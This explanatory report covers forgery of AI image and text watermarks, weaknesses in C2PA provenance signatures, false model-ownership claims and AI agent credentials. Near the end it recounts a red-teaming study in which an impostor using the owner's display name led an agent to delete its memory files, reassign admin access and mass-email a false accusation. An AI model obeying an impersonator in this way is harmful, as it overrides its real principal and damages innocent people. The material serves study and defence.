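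Lin and colleagues tie their guarantee to a key, which they suggest could belong to the user who writes the prompts. A match would then show that the text is close to something the model wrote under that user's key, but not that the user published it. If customers can compare their outputs, the marks must be frameproof, as with marked copies of a film, so that customers can't work together to forge someone else's mark. A provider that holds every key can still frame anyone.

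The forgery experiments described here all imitated a provider's watermark, so they don't measure how often a scheme would name the wrong customer. Until a supplier can provide that error rate, it would be reasonable to use a customer-level match only as a reason to look at the account's records.

### Questions for a supplier

- What does a positive result mean? "This text is close to something our model wrote" is a claim that a good watermark can support. "Our model wrote this" is not, unless the scheme can also detect edits.
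- How often does the detector accept ordinary human writing, counting every key it tries, at the length of the texts that will matter?
- Who has tried to forge the watermark, and what could they see? The answer should say how many responses they collected, whether they saw token scores or the detector's results, and whether they knew about the defences.
- What share of genuine texts does the detector accept at the same setting? A low forgery rate means little if the detector also rejects much of the model's real output.
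- What happens when one word reverses the meaning? The buyer should try this with its own texts, including a change in the last sentence.
- If the scheme uses several keys, how well could attackers sort responses by key, with and without labelled examples?
- If the scheme includes a test for forgeries, how many does it catch in a text of 500 tokens?
- Does any signature still verify after somebody copies the text from a web page into an email?
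- Who can run the detector? With a favoured-word watermark, the key that detects the mark is also the key that makes it, so everyone who holds a copy can forge. A public detector that reveals its scores can help forgers too, as Pang and colleagues showed, and they suggest adding noise to the scores.
- If the watermark names customers, how many innocent ones has it named in tests, and what can a customer use to contest the result?

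## Choosing an image watermark that resists forgery

An attacker can forge many image watermarks from a single marked picture, without the secret key or the detector. To learn a text watermark, an attacker usually has to collect thousands of a provider's responses.

A forger can put an AI provider's watermark on a harmful picture that the provider's model didn't make, so that the provider appears responsible. If the watermark encodes a customer number, that customer appears responsible too. A forger can also put the watermark on a real photograph to make it look AI-generated. Suppose Anna photographs a police officer hitting a protester, and a detector later finds an AI provider's watermark in copies of her picture. Anna then appears to have faked it, and the officer can use the watermark to deny what happened.

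### Marks in the pixels and marks in the noise

Some watermarks are added to the finished picture. One neural network changes the pixels slightly, and another detects the change. This works on any picture, including a photograph. But a stronger change is easier to see, and one too small to see may disappear when somebody passes the picture through an image generator.

Other watermarks go into the starting noise of a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator. The model begins with a long list of random numbers (16,384 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model) and turns them into a picture by removing noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt. The provider uses its key to choose the starting numbers, so it never has to alter the finished picture. To check a picture, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting numbers, then compares them with the key.

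Early versions reused one pattern in every picture, and an attacker could find it by averaging many pictures. Newer versions choose fresh numbers for each picture. In two of these, the PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading++, the watermark determines only which numbers are positive and which are negative, and these signs look random to anyone without the key.

Cryptographers call such a watermark undetectable. For every feasible attacker *A*, who may request pictures for any prompts,

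|Pr[*A* answers "marked" when the pictures are marked] − Pr[*A* answers "marked" when they are not]| ≤ ε(λ),

where ε is negligible and λ is the security parameter, as in the non-frameability game. The provider can still detect the mark, because it has the key.

### Why an undetectable mark can still be copied

Anyone with a similar diffusion model can run it backwards, without knowing any secret, to recover most of the starting noise from a published picture, along with the watermark it carries. A forger can therefore copy the mark without knowing where it is or even that it exists. Making the mark undetectable limits what an attacker can learn from a picture, but it does not prevent copying.

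The forger can use the copied noise in two ways. In reprompting, the forger has a model generate a new picture from the copied noise and a prompt of their choice, which can help pin harmful content on a provider or customer. In imprinting, the forger slightly alters an existing picture until it appears to have been generated from the copied noise, which can help discredit a real photograph.

Giving the provider several keys and picking one at random helps protect text watermarks from forgery. It does not help with image watermarks, because a forgery made from one picture carries exactly one key, as a genuine picture does.

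### How often one picture is enough

*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested both attacks on the two undetectable watermarks. The forger had one marked picture and a diffusion model, but no key and no access to the detector. When the forger used the same model as the provider, the detectors accepted 92% to 97% of reprompted pictures and 99% to 100% of imprinted ones. With an older model, the rates were 69% to 87% and 98% to 100%. The detectors accept at most one in a million unmarked pictures.

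In Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, reprompting succeeded against all six earlier noise-based watermarks tested, at rates from 91% to 100%.

Watermarks added to finished images can also be forged. Older attacks needed thousands of pictures carrying the same hidden message, or pairs of pictures with and without the mark. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) needed only one marked picture. They trained a network to detect unnatural patterns in images, without using any real watermarks, and used it to estimate the mark, which they then added to other pictures. They tested the attack on four published watermarks and concluded that it forges marks effectively, though some schemes resist it better than others.

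Press agencies and camera makers use such marks to certify real photographs. A forger who copies an agency's mark onto a fake can make the agency appear to vouch for it.

### How Tripwire-WM ties the mark to the picture

Copying works because nothing in the mark depends on what the picture shows. Tripwire-WM, which Wang and colleagues proposed in November 2026, adds that connection. It leaves the signs of the starting numbers to the existing watermark and uses their sizes, which the existing watermark ignores, to record a summary of the picture's content. Generation works as follows:

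1. The provider gives the picture a serial number and encodes it in the signs.
2. The serial number and the key determine a reference size for each of the starting numbers.
3. The model generates a draft picture from these numbers. A secret neural network reduces the draft to a 128-bit summary, trained so that pictures from the same prompt get similar summaries.
4. The provider writes the summary into the sizes, keeping the reference size to record a 0 and swapping it for another to record a 1.
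5. The model generates the final picture from the result, and the provider releases it.

The draft is needed because the summary has to describe the picture but must be in the noise before the picture is generated. The summary can be based on the draft instead, since the draft and the final picture come from the same prompt and usually show much the same thing.

The swap in step 4 has to leave the noise looking ordinary. If *F*(*a*) is the share of sizes that are smaller than *a*, the provider replaces *a* with

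swap(*a*) = *F*⁻¹(1 − *F*(*a*)).

A swap turns a size at the 10th percentile (0.126) into the one at the 90th (1.645), and vice versa. For a randomly drawn size, *F*(*a*) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is 1 − *F*(*a*). The swapped sizes therefore have the same distribution as the originals. The provider also scrambles the summary with random bits derived from the key, so that the pattern of swaps reveals nothing. Wang and colleagues proved that the resulting watermark is undetectable if the underlying one is.

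Running the model backwards recovers the numbers' sizes much less accurately than their signs, so an error-correcting code spreads the 128 bits over all 16,384 numbers. The decoder either recovers the whole summary or reports failure, except for a chance below 1 in 2 million that it returns a wrong summary.

To check a picture, the detector reads the summary from the noise and compares it with a new summary of what the picture shows. A forger who copies the noise from another picture also copies that picture's summary. If the original picture showed a sailing boat and the forgery shows a riot, the two summaries do not match.

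Some bits of the summary are more stable than others, so the detector gives them more weight. If bit *j* differs between a draft and its final picture in a fraction *p*_j of cases, agreement on that bit adds log(2(1 − *p*_j)) to the score and disagreement adds log(2*p*_j). For a bit that differs 10% of the time, agreement adds 0.59 and disagreement subtracts 1.61. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.5% of genuine pictures would pass. In the same calibration, 1.4% of unrelated pairs passed, so a few forgeries will pass by chance.

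### Four verdicts

Most watermark detectors have two possible results. Tripwire-WM has four:

| Verdict | What the detector found | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | The mark is present and the summary fits the picture | Accepts the picture as the provider's |
| Unwatermarked | There is no readable mark | Rejects it |
| Unverified | The mark is present, but the summary is unreadable, usually after heavy processing | Rejects it |
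| Forged | The mark is present, but the summary describes something else, or someone seems to have replaced the sizes | Rejects it and alerts the provider |

Rejecting a forgery protects the victim in that one case. But if the detector classes the forgery as unwatermarked, like any ordinary photograph, the provider does not learn that someone is attacking its watermark. An alert that the watermark was forged lets the provider investigate, change its keys and warn the platforms where the picture is circulating. It also gives a wrongly accused provider evidence that someone copied its mark.

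The serial number identifies the genuine picture the forger copied from, and the provider's records may show who requested it. That customer could be the forger. But if the picture was public, anyone could have copied from it, and a provider that punishes the customer may be punishing the victim of a framing attack, even though its detector recognized the forgery.

The word "forged" could also mislead people. If someone plants a mark on Anna's real photograph, the verdict will be "forged", and a newspaper might take that to mean the photograph is fake. A label such as "mark copied from another picture" would be safer.

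### Tripwire-WM and SemBind

The closest earlier defence is SemBind, which ties the signs themselves to the picture's content so that a copied mark should fail verification. It has no separate verdict for forgeries. Wang and colleagues tested both defences on the two undetectable watermarks, against a forger who had the provider's model. The ranges in the table cover both watermarks.

| Result | No defence | SemBind | Tripwire-WM |
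|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompted forgeries accepted, everyday photo captions | 96–97% | 17–46% | 1–2% |
| Reprompted forgeries accepted, prompts written for image generators | 92–95% | 38–61% | 11–13% |
| Imprinted forgeries accepted | 99–100% | 9–55% | 0% |
| Reprompted forgeries reported | None | None | 78–94% |
| Imprinted forgeries reported | None | None | 100% |
| Genuine pictures accepted | 99.7–100% | 99.5–100% | 99.0–99.6% |

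These are large improvements, though they come from the team that designed Tripwire-WM. Each imprinting result is based on only 100 forgeries, so the zeros are consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%. On a larger model, SDXL, Tripwire-WM accepted at most 2.4% of either kind of forgery and reported 80% to 98%.

False alarms matter as much as missed forgeries, because an alert may start an investigation into a customer. When genuine pictures had been blurred, compressed or similarly processed, Tripwire-WM wrongly flagged at most 1% of them as forgeries and still accepted at least 85.5%. G-Cos, an earlier add-on detector, raised an alarm on more than 95% of blurred genuine pictures, which makes its alarms nearly useless.

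The results on the second set of prompts were probably weaker because those prompts differ more from the captions used to train the secret network, and because some forgeries resembled the source picture. When the forger's prompt was among the 10% most similar to the original, 24% to 27% of forgeries passed, compared with 4% when it was among the 10% least similar.

This is a serious gap in protection against framing. The summary can distinguish a dog from a cat, but not one dog from another. If a forger takes a generated picture of a man accepting an envelope and replaces him with a recognisable politician, the new image may pass the check. Text watermarks have the same problem with small edits that change the meaning.

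Tripwire-WM also takes twice as long to generate a picture, 6 seconds instead of 3 in the researchers' tests, because of the draft.

### What happens if the network leaks

A forger who knows the design but not the secret network could try to make a forgery's summary resemble the original's. The researchers' network builds on three publicly available image models. A forger who guessed one of the three got at most 9.2% of reprompted forgeries accepted. That rose to as much as 60% for a forger who attacked all three together, and as much as 83% for one who had the network itself.

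With an extra check that slightly cleans each picture and summarises it again, the detector accepted none of these forgeries, but the attackers in that test had not adapted to the check. Unlike the key, the network has no mathematical guarantee. The researchers published their choice of models so that others could repeat the experiments, and they expect each provider to choose its own. If a provider used the published models, much of its secret would already be public.

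The tests also assumed that the forger could not query the detector. With enough queries, a forger could keep adjusting a picture until it passed, so the operator of a public detector would have to limit queries. Whoever runs the detector holds both the key and the network, so a provider that gives them to an outside checking service must trust that service not to frame it.

### How CSGuard compares

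Tripwire-WM lets a forger copy the noise and then exposes the copy. CSGuard, by Lai and colleagues, tries to stop the forger from recovering the noise accurately. Each user gets a secret matrix **A**. Partway through generation, the system multiplies **A** by its current estimate of the picture, *z*, and stores the result, **y**. It then adjusts every later estimate by the smallest amount that restores **A***z* = **y**:

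*z*′ = *z* − **A**†(**A***z* − **y**),

where **A**† is the pseudoinverse of **A**, a kind of inverse for matrices that are not square. The detector applies the same constraint when it runs the model backwards. A forger who does not have **A** takes a different path and ends up with the wrong numbers.

This cut the success rate of reprompting from 100% to 28% and added less than 1% to generation time. The detector still recognised every genuine picture. However, the reported rates appear to come from a test of only 32 pictures. If so, 28% means nine successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 47%.

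The forger in this test did not know which model the victim used. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that CSGuard is vulnerable when the forger has the same model, and they offer an additional detection step as an after-the-fact remedy. Tripwire-WM accepted at most 13.4% of forgeries in that case. The two papers used different pictures and settings, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but Tripwire-WM has stronger evidence that it resists a forger who has the victim's model. CSGuard takes less computation and may be adequate for a provider whose model is private. Each CSGuard matrix belongs to a particular user, so a leaked matrix would let someone forge pictures in that user's name.

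### SynthID in everyday use

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, is probably the one most people will encounter. By May 2026 it had marked over 100 billion images and videos (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). Its image version adds the mark to finished pixels, so Google can use one system for the output of all its models. The defences in Tripwire-WM and CSGuard do not apply directly to SynthID because they work inside the starting noise.

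A SynthID mark can also carry a hidden message that identifies a deployment or customer, up to 136 bits in the version for partners. In a test with a 0.1% false positive rate, that version recognised 99.72% of marked pictures after severe editing, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. These figures measure resistance to removal and accidental matches, not resistance to forgery.

People already treat a SynthID match as proof. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes used one to expose a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed (The Next Web, *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*). The mark had survived screenshots on several platforms. This was a good use of the technology, but the same trust in a match could make a forged mark convincing.

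In April 2026 a software developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have worked out how to strip SynthID watermarks from images and insert them into others. *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (Weatherbed, 2026, The Verge) answered "Kind of, but not really" and reported that Google denied the claim. According to AI Directory, the developer had no special access and studied about 200 test images made with Google's Gemini. According to AIChief, the developer admitted being unable to remove the watermark completely.

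In the statement AI Directory quotes, Google denied that the developer's tool could "systematically remove" SynthID watermarks. Google's denial did not address inserting them, which is what framing requires. The claim that the tool can insert watermarks came with no success rate, so it remains unproven. It is plausible, because Souček and colleagues forged watermarks using a single picture, but SynthID was not among the four watermarks they tested.

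### The public detector and the politicians' pictures

Google first tested its SynthID Detector with journalists and media professionals (Google, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*), then opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). The free website checks for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao (The News International, 2026, *Google opens SynthID detector*). Google's services handle more than a million detection requests a day, and the tool can show which parts of a partly edited picture are marked (Voss, 2026, *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*).

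A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate that checked a million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, though Google may well use a stricter setting.

Two weeks after the launch, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google's update to the detector after the investigation suggests a fault in the tool, but does not establish what went wrong with each picture. Someone could also have retouched a picture with an AI tool before the politician received it. Nobody has shown that anyone planted marks in these images, so there is no basis for calling this a framing attack.

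Earlier errors came from the software around the watermark. When Google let people check pictures by asking its Gemini chatbot, The Intercept (2026) received contradictory answers about the same image, an altered photograph of an arrest that the White House had posted. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that when someone uploaded a second file in a chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first, so a real photograph checked after an AI picture was labelled AI-made. Several Lead Stories staff reproduced the error with different images and videos.

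These mistakes happened without a forger, but they harm an innocent photographer in the same way. A fact-checker should check each picture separately, save the exact result, and see which part of the picture the detector marked. A match confined to a retouched background is weak evidence against the rest of the photograph.

### Which design to choose

A company that runs its own diffusion model, can keep its detector private, and can accept generating every picture twice should consider a design like Tripwire-WM first. It should choose its own secret network and test the design against forgeries that keep the scene but change the person, since these are the most dangerous forgeries that the published design may miss.

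A company that has to mark the output of many models, or photographs from cameras, will probably need a watermark added to the finished pixels. It should ask the supplier for the results of a forgery test in which the attacker has a single marked picture and can use any detector available to the public. If the supplier has only tested whether marks survive cropping and compression, the company doesn't know whether they can be forged. It should then not let a match count against anyone without other evidence, such as the original camera file or a signed record of the picture's history.

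Either buyer should also run the detector on several thousand real photographs of the kind it will be used on, after the usual retouching and uploading. A false positive rate measured on a laboratory's collection may not hold for politicians' publicity photographs.

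## Using signed provenance records and ownership claims

A forger can copy a watermark from one picture to another, but a digital signature over a file's exact bytes won't verify on any other file. The leading standard for signing pictures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Under it, a camera or program attaches a provenance record, or Content Credential, to each file it makes. Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

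### How a camera makes a record

In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) sets out the process. When Anna takes a photograph with a suitable camera:

1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. They may include details of the camera and a small copy of the image.
2. The camera computes a cryptographic hash of the file and stores it as another assertion. This hash may leave out parts of the file, such as some of its metadata.
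3. The camera hashes every assertion and lists the hashes in a document called the claim.
4. The camera signs the claim with a private key.
5. The camera adds the certificate for that key. It may also add a time stamp, which is a signed statement of the date from an outside authority.

Leaving out some housekeeping fields, the signature is

σ = Sign_*k*(*H*(*A*₁), *H*(*A*₂), …, *H*(*A*_n)),

where *k* is the private key, *H* is the hash function, and one of the assertions *A*₁ to *A*_n contains the hash of the picture. If a forger changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches that assertion. Correcting the assertion changes its own hash, so it no longer matches the claim, and correcting the claim invalidates the signature.

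### How a validator checks the certificate

A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a key belongs to a particular holder. The authorities on C2PA's trusted list issue certificates to hardware and software, so the signer is usually a device or program, not a photographer.

A program called a validator checks the record. It recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature, and confirms that the certificate had not expired when the camera signed, or has not expired today if there is no usable time stamp. It then checks whether the chain of certificates leads to an authority on its trust list. The specification calls a record "valid" if it passes the other checks and "trusted" only if it also passes this last one. Anyone can make their own certificate and produce a valid record, so a checker should accept only trusted records.

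An authority can also revoke a certificate before it expires, for example after a thief copies the key. C2PA uses an online query to the authority to check whether a particular certificate has been revoked. The camera or program should make this query before signing and store the result in the record. The stored result cannot reflect a later revocation, so the validator has to repeat the query.

Many validators do not check whether a certificate has been revoked. The C2PA specification directs them to try, but Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that validators can skip this check and still conform to the standard. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because a query reveals to the certificate authority which certificate someone is looking at. The researchers would prefer validators to download a list of all revoked certificates,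 which would reveal much less. C2PA rules out such lists because they can be large and slow to download.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular key signed a claim containing these hashes, and that nobody has changed the hashed bytes since. It does not prove that the scene was real. If Anna photographs a staged event or a picture on a screen, her camera signs the result as it would any other photograph.

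A signed record does not prove that a person named in it made the file. The specification attributes some assertions to the signer and lists others as "gathered" from elsewhere. Anything a person types in belongs with the gathered assertions. If somebody enters Anna's name as the author in an editing program, the program may sign a record containing her name, although neither Anna nor the program's maker has vouched for it. Tying a record to a person requires a separate statement signed by the holder of a personal credential, as Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* describes. A buyer should check that the validator displays these kinds of statement differently.

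### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA records to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, saying it aimed to protect people and businesses from the effects of falsified images. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

The fault was in the multiple exposure mode, which lays a new exposure over a picture already on the memory card. The camera accepted a picture from a second Z6III on which Horshack had not enabled C2PA, and signed the result. His first signed picture read "Hacked by Horshack!" He later obtained a valid signature on an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

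The attack required a prepared file and a camera with a certificate, but Horshack did not have to steal a key or break any cryptography. He published his pictures as demonstrations. A fake showing Anna at the scene of a burglary could have carried an equally valid signature.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. This stopped more cameras from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. About two weeks later, Nikon emailed owners that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. By 22 September, according to PetaPixel, validators that checked for revocation were rejecting Horshack's pictures. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation later, to November.

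The revocation also affected owners who had done nothing wrong, including those who had never used multiple exposure. Nikon told owners that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". If a photographer had covered a protest that week, a careful validator would now reject the record for those pictures, just as it would reject a forgery. To defend the pictures, the photographer would need other evidence, such as the original camera files or copies an editor had received at the time. A checker should therefore never treat a revoked certificate as evidence that its owner faked anything.

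Meanwhile, validators with weaker checks still accepted the forgeries. Common tools did not check for revocation unless the user changed a setting, and Horshack asked the developers of one to make the check automatic. He thought Nikon had done all it could. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. More than six months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's validator reported a forged image's signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

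### False dates and places

Golaszewski and colleagues also found ways to make a genuine record misleading. The time stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp. They replaced the time stamp on a picture, and validators displayed the new date without a warning. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement from one should only make a picture look newer. That could still hurt Anna if she needs to show that she had a picture first.

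Signed photographs can also carry false locations. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's coordinates in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover. The researchers changed the coordinates, and a validator did not detect the change and displayed the false location. C2PA holds that a signer is responsible for coordinates only if it includes them among its own assertions, not if they are in ordinary metadata. That rule is reasonable for engineers, but a juror looking at a map on a validator's screen is unlikely to know it.

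Signed provenance records can also stop validating as they age. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

C2PA certifies products under a conformance programme, but the researchers report that the programme relies largely on suppliers' own statements and does not examine source code. Some of the researchers' suggestions appeared in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the specification. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

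### When a record and a watermark disagree

A picture can have a valid record of human editing and also an AI company's watermark. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced 500 such pictures. They generated images with AI, added a watermark, and signed records that described an edit but omitted the field for AI generation. The specification permits this omission, and they didn't need anyone else's key to sign the records. The public checking site of Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, which makes software for C2PA records, displayed a test image as human-edited. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the researchers' certificate.

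They then tested a simple rule that uses both signals. If the record is valid and does not disclose AI use, but the detector finds an AI watermark, the rule labels the picture an "authenticated fake". It classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including pictures they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot.

This result is less useful for protecting innocent people than it looks. Every picture in the test was AI-generated, and the researchers controlled both the watermark and the signing. Earlier experiments showed that a forger can add an AI provider's watermark to a real photograph. If someone does this to Anna's photograph and then saves it with a program that signs its edits, the rule will label her picture a fake. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) takes the safer view that a disagreement is a concrete reason for a reviewer to investigate.

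The reviewer can start with the hash. Planting a watermark changes the pixels, so the camera's original record will no longer match the altered picture. If that record still matches, either the mark was already there when the camera signed the picture or the detection is a false positive. If the only matching record comes from an editing program, the mark could have been added at any time before that edit. If Anna's original file has a matching camera record and no watermark, somebody planted the mark or used an AI tool on a later copy.

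| Signed record | AI watermark | What could explain it | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None found | Almost anything, since most uploads and all screenshots remove records | Leave the origin open |
| None | Found | AI generation, a small AI edit, a planted mark or a detector error | Ask for the original file |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | AI generation or editing | Accept that AI was involved, but check who signed before naming anyone |
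| Valid, discloses AI | None found | A generator that adds no mark, or a mark lost in editing | Ask the signer what its software did |
| Valid, does not disclose AI | Found | An omitted disclosure, a planted mark, a camera fault like Nikon's or a detector error | Compare earlier versions and make no accusation yet |
| Valid, does not disclose AI | None found | A real photograph, or an AI image with no surviving mark | Rely on the record only as far as the signer deserves trust |

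Watermarks and provenance labels will often be missing. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels.

C2PA also lets software use a watermark or a perceptual hash to search for a picture's provenance record after a website has stripped it. But somebody could craft a picture that matches another picture's record, so the specification requires the validator to reject a recovered record if the cryptographic hash does not match. A resized copy will fail that test too, so a recovered record can help locate the original but does not prove where the copy came from.

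### Supporters and critics of C2PA

Supporters emphasise the benefits to honest publishers. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) argues that signed records can protect authors from impersonation and help readers distinguish trusted sources from others, though trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) notes that anyone can verify a signature. A newspaper can therefore let everyone check its signatures without letting anyone forge them, which is an advantage over watermarks whose detectors need the secret key. C2PA (2025) says its conformance programme also covers the separate trust list for time-stamping authorities.

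Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* draws on the experience of journalists, filmmakers and human rights defenders to warn that even successful provenance systems could increase surveillance if they lack proper safeguards. C2PA lists privacy among its design goals and encourages suppliers to let creators control what a record includes.

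The critics have the stronger case when a record would be used against someone. A news agency checking its own photographers' files knows which cameras they use and can call them. A court that receives an unfamiliar file has neither advantage, and may not know whether its validator checks for revocation.

### False claims that a company copied a model

Companies also need to prove ownership of AI models, which are expensive to train and possible to steal. An owner can teach a model to give odd answers to a secret set of inputs, such as labelling a particular picture of a cat as a lorry. If a competitor's model gives the same odd answers, it is probably a copy. Another method, called fingerprinting, finds distinctive answers in a model that the owner has already trained. A judge puts the *n* secret inputs to the suspect's model *F* and computes

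agreement = (number of inputs *x*_i for which *F*(*x*_i) is the odd answer *y*_i) / *n*.

The judge upholds the accusation if the agreement exceeds a threshold. Most designers of these schemes have worried about a thief who tries to keep the agreement below it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, studied how an accuser can falsely claim that a competitor copied their model. The accuser chooses inputs that cause almost any model trained for the same task to make the same mistakes, so a competitor's independently trained model will appear to be a copy of the accuser's. The accuser needs data similar to the competitor's training data but does not need access to the competitor's model, which may not exist yet.

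The researchers tested six schemes on three collections of images, with 100 secret inputs each time. They set one threshold halfway between the typical results for independent models and for copies, which they considered most realistic. The false claims passed it every time. At a stricter threshold, based on the copy with the lowest agreement, one scheme resisted the false claims on two of the collections and another resisted them in a single test. A threshold that strict also makes real thieves harder to catch.

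One target was Amazon's Rekognition service, whose design and training data the researchers did not know. It gave the chosen wrong answers to 68% of the inputs, above the highest threshold (59%) for any of the five schemes that count answers. The sixth scheme looks for signs that the suspect trained on the accuser's data. Its score for Amazon rose from zero with honest evidence to 99.9 out of 100 with manipulated evidence. Making a set of inputs took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the accuser's own models.

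These experiments covered image classifiers, not the large language models at the centre of today's disputes over copying. The results also may not apply to models trained on rare or private data. However, later schemes had the same weakness. *FIT-Print* (2025) tested false claims against three fingerprinting methods and found that independent models appeared about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more so. It proposes fingerprints with a specific target, so that a general resemblance between two models' answers is not enough to support a claim.

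Suspects can train their models to resist misleading inputs, but this takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training and can reduce accuracy. In one test by Liu and colleagues, it reduced agreement from 94.3% to 32.5%, which would still exceed one scheme's halfway threshold of 29%. The model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%.

### Dated commitments

Photographers and model owners can protect themselves by committing to a file, a model or a set of secret inputs before any dispute. The owner computes a commitment like those in message franking, then either has an outside authority date it or posts it on a dated public board. This defeats an accuser who waits for a competitor's model to appear and then invents evidence to fit it.

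A date shows only that somebody had the material by then. If Ben obtains Anna's unpublished photograph and commits to it first, he will have the earlier date. The date also has to be secure, and C2PA's time stamps are not, because they can be replaced. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting a dated statement inside the signed data, where nobody could swap it unnoticed. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that even had a dated commitment.

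A date also doesn't stop the false claims that Liu and colleagues tested, because they assumed that the accuser had made a dated commitment before the competitor's model existed. But it does limit the accuser to inputs that fool models in general, so the judge can train several independent models and try the secret inputs on them. If those models are also identified as copies, the judge should reject the claim. Without a date, this check is much weaker, because the accuser could tailor the inputs to the competitor's model alone. The judge must also keep accusers from studying the test models, and should limit or charge for disputes so that nobody can learn to pass the check by trial and error.

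## Issuing credentials to AI agents

A signature on a photograph usually identifies a camera or a program, not the person who used it. Tracing an AI agent's actions to a person is even harder. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks such as sending email, buying tickets or changing files, often while nobody is watching. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. If a shop receives a fraudulent order from "Anna's agent", it has to find out whether her agent sent it and, if so, whether she asked for it.

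An agent credential is the data an agent presents to show which agent it is and for whom it acts. Many agents have no credential of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. If five agents share a key, the key cannot show which of them took a given action.

### What an impostor would need

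| Credential | What an impostor needs | What stays unproved when the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| A self-declared name | Nothing | Everything |
| An account or display name | For the display name, any account; for the account itself, its password | Who is using the account |
| A shared secret, such as an API key | A copy of the secret | Which of its holders used it |
| A signed web request | The private key, or a copied signature that has not expired | Who runs the agent, and whether anyone authorised the request |
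| A delegation token naming principal and permissions | The token and, in better designs, the agent's private key too | Whether the principal asked for this particular act |
| A credential for one running copy, backed by hardware | Control of that copy, of the hardware or of the issuer | Whose instructions the copy was following |

Self-declared names are still common. Web crawlers identify themselves with a line of text that any program can send. Some newer agents have an Agent Card, a published file listing their name, skills and web address. The publisher can sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party vouches for its contents.

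### The false owner in *Agents of Chaos*

Display names are not much better, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues found in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, could run commands on their own machines, and talked to people on the chat service Discord.

One agent, Ash, belonged to Chris. A researcher asked Ash for information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed the trick because the account's permanent Discord ID number had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicions and accepted the impostor as its owner. It followed the impostor's orders to delete the files that held its memory and instructions, change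 its name and reassign administrative access.

In a later test, a researcher impersonated Chris in the same way and told Ash that a named man was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, and several recipients asked about it within minutes. The trick could have harmed two innocent people, the man named in the email and Chris, whose agent had sent it. Anyone who checked the sender would have found Ash's real account.

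These are single demonstrations, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does. Some of the researchers' other attempts at manipulation failed. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without permanent IDs. A more capable model might treat more requests as suspicious, but it still can't distinguish two people called Chris unless it can check more than their names.

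### What was confirmed about Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Each agent identified itself to the site by sending an API key, which is a secret string. Anyone with a copy of such a key can use it, which is why NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that static API keys do not prove identity.

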